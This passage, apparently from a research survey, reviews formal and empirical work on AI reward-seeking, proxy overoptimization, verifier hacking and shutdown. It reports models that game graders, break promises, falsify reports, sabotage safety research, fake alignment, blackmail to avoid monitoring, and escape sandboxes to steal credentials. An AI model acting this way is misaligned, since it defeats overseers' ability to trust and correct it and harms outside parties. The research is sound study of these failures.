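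Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained the program on hand-built examples of such positions, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and used a different type of neural network. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

A modeler can describe the coin agent as optimal by correcting the reward function. If the model rewards reaching the end of the level, the optimal policy does roughly what the agent did. This does not work for KataGo, because losing a winnable game is not optimal under any reward we would plausibly attribute to it. KataGo has the intended goal but lacks the skill to pursue it in certain positions.

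Such a weakness barely affects average performance. If these positions came up in one ordinary game in 100,000, losing every one of them would lower the win rate by 0.001 percentage points, but the attacker makes them come up in nearly every game. An operator who relies on an agent being close to optimal therefore has to know how often it will meet situations where it isn't, and an opponent can make those situations more common.

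Researchers still cannot generally predict which goal an agent will appear to pursue in a new environment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on sequences of one or more tasks. They compared over 100 training sequences in more than 250 environments that the agents had not trained in, and identified salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour there.

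### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) adapts the power-seeking theorems to agents like the one in CoinRun. The paper assumes that the agent learns some reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

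The theorem puts a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that pays its reward once. If the agent carries on, it can reach other new states and return to some of them repeatedly. The discounted number of visits to such a state is calculated as in the earlier theorems, except that the sum starts, undiscounted, at the next step. The proof uses the states for which this number can exceed 1:

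1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutting down is optimal. The final state must have a higher reward than any of these other states, because otherwise returning to one of them would be worth more.
2. Swap the final state's reward with that of one of the other states. Shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap does not change any reward it received there. Krakovna and Kramár conclude that the new goal is also compatible with training.
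4. If there are n such states, there are n such swaps. By the counting argument of Turner and Tadepalli, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown.

With three such states, the share is at least 75%. More states qualify as the discount factor γ rises. A state the agent can stay in qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

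Krakovna and Kramár list the assumptions they would like others to relax or test:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- it is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is high;
- the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) comments that this moves the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training but does not remove it. The agent must still act optimally for its learned goal, both during and after training, so the theorem applies to agents like the one in CoinRun but not to failures like KataGo's.

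The second assumption is the hardest to accept, and the coin agent is evidence against it. Every state in a level with a moved coin is new, so the training record does not limit what reward that state could have. An agent with a randomly chosen compatible goal could therefore head for any part of the level. The real agent consistently ran to the end, presumably because the new levels looked like the old ones. Training affects what an agent does in new situations through such similarities, and the theorem does not account for them.

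The assumption about rewards also matters. If an agent receives only negative rewards while it keeps running, such as a penalty for every turn, shutting down ends the losses and can be the best choice for a great many goals.

Step 3 also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training, a condition missing from the list. Without it, the swap can produce a goal that is incompatible with the training record. Suppose the coding agent could have disabled its stop control throughout training and never did. A goal that puts a very high reward on *unstoppable* would have made disabling the control optimal, so the training record rules out that goal even though the agent never visited that state. The theorem therefore fits an agent that first gets write access after deployment better than one that had it throughout training.

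Puria (2026) similarly argues in *Puria's Shortform* that developers training real models should be clear about whether a change targets a model's actions or the motivations behind them. Many goals are compatible with a training record because it contains only actions.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of what developers can do about the new states. A principal, such as a developer or an employer, trains an agent to take certain actions in some states. The agent follows its training in those states and adjusts its bias, the difference between its preferences and the principal's. It chooses the new bias to minimize a weighted average of its losses under its old and new preferences. In the untrained states, it acts optimally given the new bias.

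In this model, the principal should over-correct by training the agent past the ideal action. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an agent's actions are 10 units too high, and training moves this bias halfway toward the error in the trained actions. Training the agent to act perfectly in one tenth of states leaves a bias of 5 in the rest. Training it to act k units too low in those states instead leaves a bias of 5 − k/2 in the rest. If losses are squared errors, the average loss is 0.1k² + 0.9(5 − k/2)², which falls from 22.5 at k = 0 to a minimum of 6.9 at k = 6.9.

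The result depends on how the agent generalizes. Gao and Wolitzky prove that if every possible pattern of biases is allowed, the principal no longer benefits from considering untrained states when choosing the training. Krakovna and Kramár similarly place no restrictions on the agent's goals outside training, so their theorem leaves out whatever makes training useful in new situations. Gao and Wolitzky also find that under-correcting, or not training at all, can be optimal if the principal is sufficiently pessimistic about how the agent will change.

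### A toy model of reward-seeking

The goal of doing whatever the grader rewards fits almost any training record. Researchers call an agent reward-seeking if it reasons about what the grader or training process will reward and acts on the answer. *Physics of RL*, posted in March 2026, uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning makes such reasoning common.

The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into two kinds. In some it reasons about the reward, and in the others it relies on local skill, meaning whatever it has learned about doing the task directly. Each approach has its own success rate, and either can in principle become perfect. Three processes run at once:

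- The approach with the higher success rate becomes more common. The difference between the two rates is the skill gap.
- Each approach improves the more the agent uses it, at a speed called its learnability.
- In training with several environments, a change in one also carries over to the others, more strongly if they are similar. Both the habit of reasoning about the reward and the two skills can transfer.

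In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local skill in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate, and local skill may improve too slowly to catch up. Or reward-seeking may start with no advantage but soon gain one by improving faster.

In a simplified calculation with invented numbers, how often an agent ends up reasoning about the reward depends on how quickly its other attempts improve. Suppose the agent reasons about the reward in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. At each training step, the log-odds of reasoning about the reward (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that do so) rise by the difference between the two success rates. If the lower rate catches up steadily over 20 steps, the difference averages 0.1, so the log-odds rise by 2 and the share ends at about 7%. If catching up takes 60 steps,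 the log-odds rise by 6 and the share ends at about 80%. Once the success rates are equal, the reward no longer favors either approach.

Now suppose that there are 21 environments and each step trains the agent in one of them. Local skill does not transfer and still needs 20 steps in its own environment to catch up. The habit does transfer, so an increase in one environment produces a tenth of that increase in each of the others. The share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning is then:

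| Training steps in total | One environment | 21 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 2% |
| 420 | 7% | 80% |

With 420 steps, more varied training makes reward-seeking dominant, because training in every environment strengthens it, while each local skill has to develop separately. With only 20 steps, more varied training has the opposite effect, because reward-seeking has had little time to develop in any environment. *Physics of RL* assumes that training continues until nothing more changes, which corresponds to the second row.

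The post's main prediction is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. With enough environments, reward-seeking can then become dominant even if it is initially very rare. On a log-log plot, the boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. The pattern also appeared in simulations that placed environments at random in an abstract space, weakened transfer with distance, and gave each environment its own starting values and learning speeds.

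### Assumptions and proposed tests

The author calls several assumptions unrealistic:

- Getting better at the task directly does not make the agent any better at it when it reasons about the reward.
- The effects of transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.
- A single number can represent reward-seeking.

The first of these probably makes reward-seeking look less likely than it is. An agent that knows what the grader checks for still has to write the code, so local skill should help it too. Readers of the post pointed out an omission that has the opposite effect. Reasoning about the grader takes effort, and an agent gains little from it if it only works when the agent also has local skill.

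The rule for how habits grow also matters. In the calculation above, the log-odds rise by the whole skill gap at every step, which is a form of replicator dynamics. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses such dynamics to analyze the training of another kind of language model, but describes them as an idealization rather than what standard policy-gradient updates actually do. If a single parameter sets the log-odds, a policy gradient multiplies the rise by p(1 − p), which is small for a rare habit because the agent rarely tries it.

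With a constant skill gap of 0.2, the first rule takes a habit from 1% to 50% in about 23 steps, and from 0.1% to 50% in about 35. The second rule takes about 540 steps from 1% and 5,060 from 0.1%. Starting with a habit that is ten times rarer therefore takes about 1.5 times as long under the first rule and more than nine times as long under the second. A forecast of how much variety is enough to make reward-seeking dominant would depend heavily on which rule is used.

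Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model has before reinforcement learning affect which solution it ends up with. Two developers who use identical rewards could therefore get different agents.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set its quantities. They would first create environments where reasoning about the grader gives a measurable advantage, then finetune a language model to reason that way more often, which would reduce the training needed for the experiment. Reinforcement learning in one environment at a time would show whether this reasoning becomes more frequent along an S-shaped curve, whether larger skill gaps speed up its growth, and how much of each skill carries over to other environments. Training in many environments at once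 would show whether a rarer habit can still take over. According to the paper, analyzing existing large training runs instead would be hopelessly difficult because nobody could study the assumptions one by one.

Until someone runs these tests, the toy model is a poor basis for choosing safeguards. Puria uses it to consider a proposal to make reward-seeking less likely by removing general knowledge about grading from an AI's training data. Current AIs tend to follow automated graders' criteria to the letter, but they seem to do this less when they think a human is judging them. If they knew less about automated graders, training might still reinforce the same literal compliance, and they might then apply it to humans too. Puria does not think this is the most likely outcome, but no one can use the toy model to rule it out without measuring how these habits transfer.

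### Identities and predictions about traits

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research in December 2026, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is a property, such as reward-seeking, that a model shows at a certain rate, and the framework measures the training pressures that make it more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report that they verified the framework empirically across several training pipelines and models. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

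A decomposition of this kind can contain both identities, which hold for any training process because of how their terms are defined, and empirical predictions, which an experiment could refute. In a separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an identity that makes the difference easy to see.

Let s(x, a) be the amount of a trait in the model's output a to an input x, and let P(x, a) be the probability of that pair. The model's trait level is the average of s:

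T = Σ P(x, a) s(x, a)

A training step changes the probabilities to P′ and may change the scores to s′. Define the weight ω = P′/P as the factor by which the pair's probability changes. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old ones is also 1, as long as the step does not create outputs that were impossible before. If E is the average under the old probabilities and Δs = s′ − s, then

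ΔT = E[ω s′] − E[s]
 = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]
 = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The last line, which uses E[ω] = 1, is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance measures selection, which is how much more or less likely the step makes outputs with the trait. The second term, transmission, measures how the scores of the outputs change. Transmission is zero for a trait we can read off the output, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, since training may change how the network represents them.

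Suppose an agent reads the grader's files in 10% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those and 50% of the others. Its overall success rate is 53%. If a training step multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + (reward − 0.53), the share of attempts in which it reads the files grows by a factor of 1.27, to 12.7%. This increase of 0.027 equals the covariance between reading the files and reward, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3.

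The identity would hold for any other set of weights, even a random one. It cannot be used to predict the increase, because calculating ω requires the probabilities after the step. The prediction in this example came from assuming that the weights depend on reward in a particular way. Predicting several steps ahead would also require assuming that the success rates stay at 80% and 50%, or knowing how they change.

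Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but other traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and less common if they correlated negatively. They call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. To measure how much the model deferred to the user, they tested it on 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, and counted how often changing the hint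 changed the answer to match.

The cumulative estimates from the Price equation closely followed the measured changes in deference. Since the equation is an identity, this mainly shows that a sample of responses is enough to estimate its terms accurately. More surprisingly, models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. An optimal policy would do the arithmetic, which earns the full reward whatever the hint. Following the hint probably was easier to learn and earned more reward at first for a model that often got the sums wrong.

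A modeler who solved this environment for its optimal policy would therefore have predicted no deference to wrong hints, but some of the trained models almost always deferred to them. The model is tiny and the training was short, so larger models may well learn to do the arithmetic instead. Still, the experiment shows that a reward that depends only on correct answers can reinforce deference to hints, even though this produces errors when the hints are wrong.

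### Four versions of o3

Reward-seeking is harder to measure than deference because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, an agent that wants to please the grader behaves identically to one that wants to do what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

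They finetuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader prefers. Suppose the documents describe a preference for one style of code and the model starts writing in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

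grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to copy.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. For each version, they finetuned 36 models, one for each combination of the three style choices, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

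On average, later versions sided with the grader against each of the other three parties more than earlier versions did. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a broken promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

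The promise task also tested honesty. A model must promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and in the other version these are reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
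|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking a promise were about twice as high under the first belief, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

On the promise task, predicting that the model would make the choice the grader would reward would have been right about nine times in ten for the late version, but much less reliable for the early version. The assumption that an agent acts to maximize reward can therefore become more accurate as training continues, even if Turner is right that nothing guarantees it. But the model acts on its belief about what will be rewarded, and that belief can be false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted on false beliefs about their grader.

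Several checks support the method. When the researchers trained models to please a particular party, the method identified that party in most cases, though a model trained to please users still favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for one choice of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

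Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may cheat by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about the reward, and that a reward-seeking model may never cheat. The larger gaps in the cheating models are therefore only indirect support for the method.

The study is limited to one training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions of o3 had not been through the safety training that might have changed the result. Finetuning on invented documents also produces a new model, which the study did not compare broadly with the original to see what else had changed. In the early version, broken promises became much less common after finetuning on either set of documents, probably because both sets mentioned honesty so often.

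### A null result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. That training used verifiable rewards, which a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The effect may be absent in Olmo 3, which probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Even in o3, the effect was small at the early stage. If the toy model is right, less varied training would also give reward-seeking less of an advantage. Olmo 3 is probably a smaller model as well, and it may not reason about graders well enough to benefit from reward-seeking.

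The method may also have missed an effect that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training repeatedly before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model may only mean the setup does not suit it. Their warning is worth taking seriously because Kimi K2.5 changed only slightly, even though Redwood had deliberately trained it to cheat. The documents were about OpenAI, so they may have been less relevant to another company's model, but Redwood also thought Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply.

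Suppose the method misses reward-seeking in half of the unfamiliar models that have it, and correctly finds none in 95% of the models that don't. A null result then lowers the odds that Olmo 3 is reward-seeking by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95/0.5). If the method missed 5% of cases instead of half, the factor would be 19.

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers could first train a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader and apply the same method to it. If the method detects the change, the original null result becomes much stronger evidence. They could then continue the reinforcement learning on the ordinary version, once with a few kinds of environment and once with many, and measure the grader gap during training. If both runs used the same amount of computation, comparing them would also test the prediction about varied training.

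## Proxy rewards: a formal prediction compared with measured curves

An agent that earns high rewards from its grader serves its developers only as long as the grader rewards what they want. Developers can rarely measure that directly, so they reward a proxy, such as the share of tests that pass or a score from a model that predicts human ratings. Goodhart's law is the informal claim that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Some researchers have formalized this claim by modeling how performance on the true goal changes as an agent gets better at raising the proxy, and others have measured that change in language models.

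### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. A person's utility rises with every attribute, but a resource limit prevents them from all being high at once. A robot gets a proxy for that utility, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

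Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7:

| | Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
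|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the system started with too little ad revenue and engagement. It then falls as the system gives up more and more diversity and well-being for smaller gains.

The paper's first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one could still fall, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

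The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit, meaning that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first is that, within the resource limit, no attribute can rise or fall indefinitely while utility stays above some fixed level. The second is that the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

Suppose utility is s₁ + s₂ and the proxy is s₁ alone. If the resource limit is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, the condition fails. The robot can move any amount from s₂ to s₁, and utility stays at 10. If the limit is exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, the condition holds. Now s₁ can get ever closer to 0.693 but never reach it, and the robot keeps lowering s₂ to get closer. Lowering s₂ from −5 to −10 raises s₁ by only 0.003 but reduces utility from −4.3 to −9.3.

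Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of the second theorem, but it does not quite fit. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the recommender, resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so lowering an attribute further below zero uses more resources. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, and utility ends at 14.1 instead of falling without limit.

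### Where real training departs from the model

| Condition in the model | How real training can break it |
|---|---|
| The proxy completely ignores something people value | A reward model trained on human ratings reflects most of what raters notice, though inaccurately |
| More of one attribute leaves less room for the others | Some attributes help each other, as when clear code is easier to get through its tests |
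| Utility cannot stay up while an attribute changes without limit | Nobody can check this without writing down people's utility |
| Omitted attributes can fall very far | A bad answer to a trivia question does little harm, though an agent with access to a company's servers can do a lot |
| The agent raises the proxy as far as possible | Training stops when the budget runs out, and trained policies are rarely optimal |
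| The proxy never changes | Developers fix faulty environments and collect new ratings |

Training most clearly breaks the last two conditions. The last one matters for prevention, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can update the proxy along the way may do better. The fifth matters more for prediction, because the theorems describe only where optimization ends. In the recommender example, utility stays at or above its starting value until the proxy reaches 14, out of a maximum of 14.14, so a system that stopped before the last 1% of the proxy's range would have left the designers no worse off than at the start.

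### The geometry of a turning point

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a similar turning point arises in MDPs, which have no explicit attributes or resource limit. They describe each policy by a visit distribution like those in the power-seeking theorems, but with an entry for each action in each state. Together, these distributions form a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its entries, so a reward function sets the direction in which training pushes the policy through the shape. The angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and it is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way.

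For simplicity, suppose the shape is flat and has corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 3). The true reward is y and the proxy is x + y, whose direction is 45 degrees from that of the true reward. Starting from (0, 0), the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move diagonally, which raises both rewards until the path meets an edge at (2, 2). The agent can then raise the proxy only by following the edge to (4, 1), which increases the proxy from 4 to 5 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The edge has the same role as the resource limit in the other model. If the shape were a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (3, 3), the diagonal path would end at the best point for both rewards, so the angle alone doesn't determine whether the proxy does harm.

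Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environments, proxies and settings, using small grids, random MDPs and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That share depends on how the researchers chose the proxies, which they made by blending the true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions. Real designers choose proxies for a reason and may make quite different mistakes, so the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

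### The curves measured in 2022

Measuring the effect in language models requires knowing the true reward of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true preferences. They had this "gold" model compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model of the GPT-3 family against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

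They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. To measure how far either method moves the model's behavior from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

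- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model, including its size. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the best-of-n gain peaks at 0.6 when d = 2, which takes about 147 samples. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. This is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues tested only up to 60,000 samples, or d ≈ 3.2. With the same constants, the formula for reinforcement learning would peak at about d = 20. In practice each method has its own constants, and reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for a similar gain.

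The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment any further. The formula then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicted this pattern of a gain followed by a loss, but it gives no values for α and β, which strongly affect the turning point. If β were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the peak would move from 147 samples to about 22,000. A developer who knew only the theorem could not tell whether 1,000 samples would be too few or too many.

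The curves also provide some evidence about why the true reward falls. If the proxy equaled the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would gain half a unit of true reward for every unit of proxy, so the true reward would never fall. Such noise therefore doesn't explain the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues note that this resembles a proxy that omits a relevant attribute, but they did not test the explanation separately.

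The true reward can follow patterns other than a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always overstates the true reward by the same amount. This proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the best of more samples does no harm. Other proxies lower the true reward from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which can be a low point instead of a peak.

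### Newer reward models

The models in the 2022 experiments are now old, and the gold model's scores may differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They first proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most

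σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger K cannot raise this limit because the comparisons do not contain enough information to pick better answers. The formula limits the gain but does not imply that the true reward will fall.

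In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. This rule fit much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, though for the smallest proxy it fit hardly better than log M. Returns diminish quickly under this rule, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 11%. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights existing answers, so they did not test whether the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning still holds.

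### Rewards checked by programs

Much current training, like Olmo 3's, uses rewards checked by programs instead of learned reward models. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward in best-of-n sampling. When answers were selected by running each candidate program, the score was still rising at 2,048 samples. When a learned checker selected them, the true reward peaked near 512 samples and then fell. A further experiment repeatedly retrained the learned checker on the results of running the programs it scored highest. Over ten rounds, the true reward of its choices roughly doubled, while that of a fixed checker's choices declined slightly. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's point about updating the proxy.

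Programs that check answers can be wrong too. For example, a test suite may accept faulty code. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately put errors into the checker. Random errors, and a tendency to reject correct answers in a certain format, only slowed learning. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, progress stalled early.

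The most informative comparison is between two checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models' accuracy leveled off below what training with a correct checker achieved. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models learned to open with "Certainly" and then do the sum as before, but to earn the reward for "python" they wrote Python-like code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The outcome therefore depended on whether the exploit competed with the real task, and the resource limit in the formal model creates a similar competition. The checker's overall error rate did not predict the outcome, since one pattern of errors led to collapse while another with a higher error rate led only to a plateau.

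*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true reward of every answer can be calculated exactly. Models, most with about 4 billion parameters, had to name the features that determined whether an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. One faulty checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. It ignored precision, so a model could satisfy it by naming nearly every feature, and one late explanation listed eight when three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell to 0.67 because the model's explanations had become less precise.

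A checker that looked only at the final decision was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones, but it did less damage. Almost every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. By testing a checker on prepared explanations and running a short pilot, Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which type of failure it would cause. The padding problem recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied, and five planned attempts to explain the variation produced no reliable rule.

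A developer without access to the true reward may not notice any of this. In small experiments with neural networks, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the checker accepted more and more answers, but the share of correct ones eventually fell. Correctness could have changed in several ways that fit the same training record, and a developer could tell them apart only by auditing some of the accepted answers.

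### When cheating spreads to other behavior

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, whether or not the agent is reward-seeking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on. They trained models in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share their developers' goals.

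None of the formal models of proxies includes an outcome like this. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent damages something only when doing so frees resources for the proxy, and sabotaging safety research does not help code pass its tests. In an MDP, changing the policy in one state does not change it in others unless the modeler adds a rule for how the agent generalizes. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves describe a single score.

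The effect also depends on how the training prompt describes cheating, which a model of actions and rewards would normally leave out. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more likely to blackmail someone to avoid monitoring or to frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. A modeler who merged the two prompts into one state because they lead to the same rewards would be unable to predict this difference.

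Even this detail is hard to use for prediction. Jose and Stastny also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents to teach it that cheating is acceptable. When asked, the model then described cheating as acceptable, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

Other groups have found less spread from cheating to broader misbehavior, or none. In one set of experiments with open models, nearly all the models learned to cheat, but broader misbehavior appeared inconsistently and mostly in two of the six tests. Another group trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b in a wider range of coding environments. Both models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but scored about the same as before on tests of broader misalignment. Both did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behavior. The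 groups used different models, environments and ways of introducing the cheats, and nobody has yet established which difference matters. Researchers have also mentioned unpublished failed attempts, so the published results may make the spread look more common than it is.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found a different pattern in a much larger model, one the size of Anthropic's Opus. They trained it in 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations based on the recent cybersecurity incidents, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. But where there was no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sabotage of research and no attempts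 to preserve itself. They report that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed a problem.

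## Shutdown models and shutdown experiments

The operator in the stop-control example sends stop requests at random, so the agent learns nothing from them. Real operators usually have a reason for stopping an agent, which the agent might take into account. Formal models of shutdown differ in how they treat such reasons. Since 2025, researchers have also tested how language models respond to shutdown.

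### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which the person knows but the robot can only estimate. *Human Control* (2023) treats one-step models like this as snapshots of a longer interaction in which the system could shut down at any moment.

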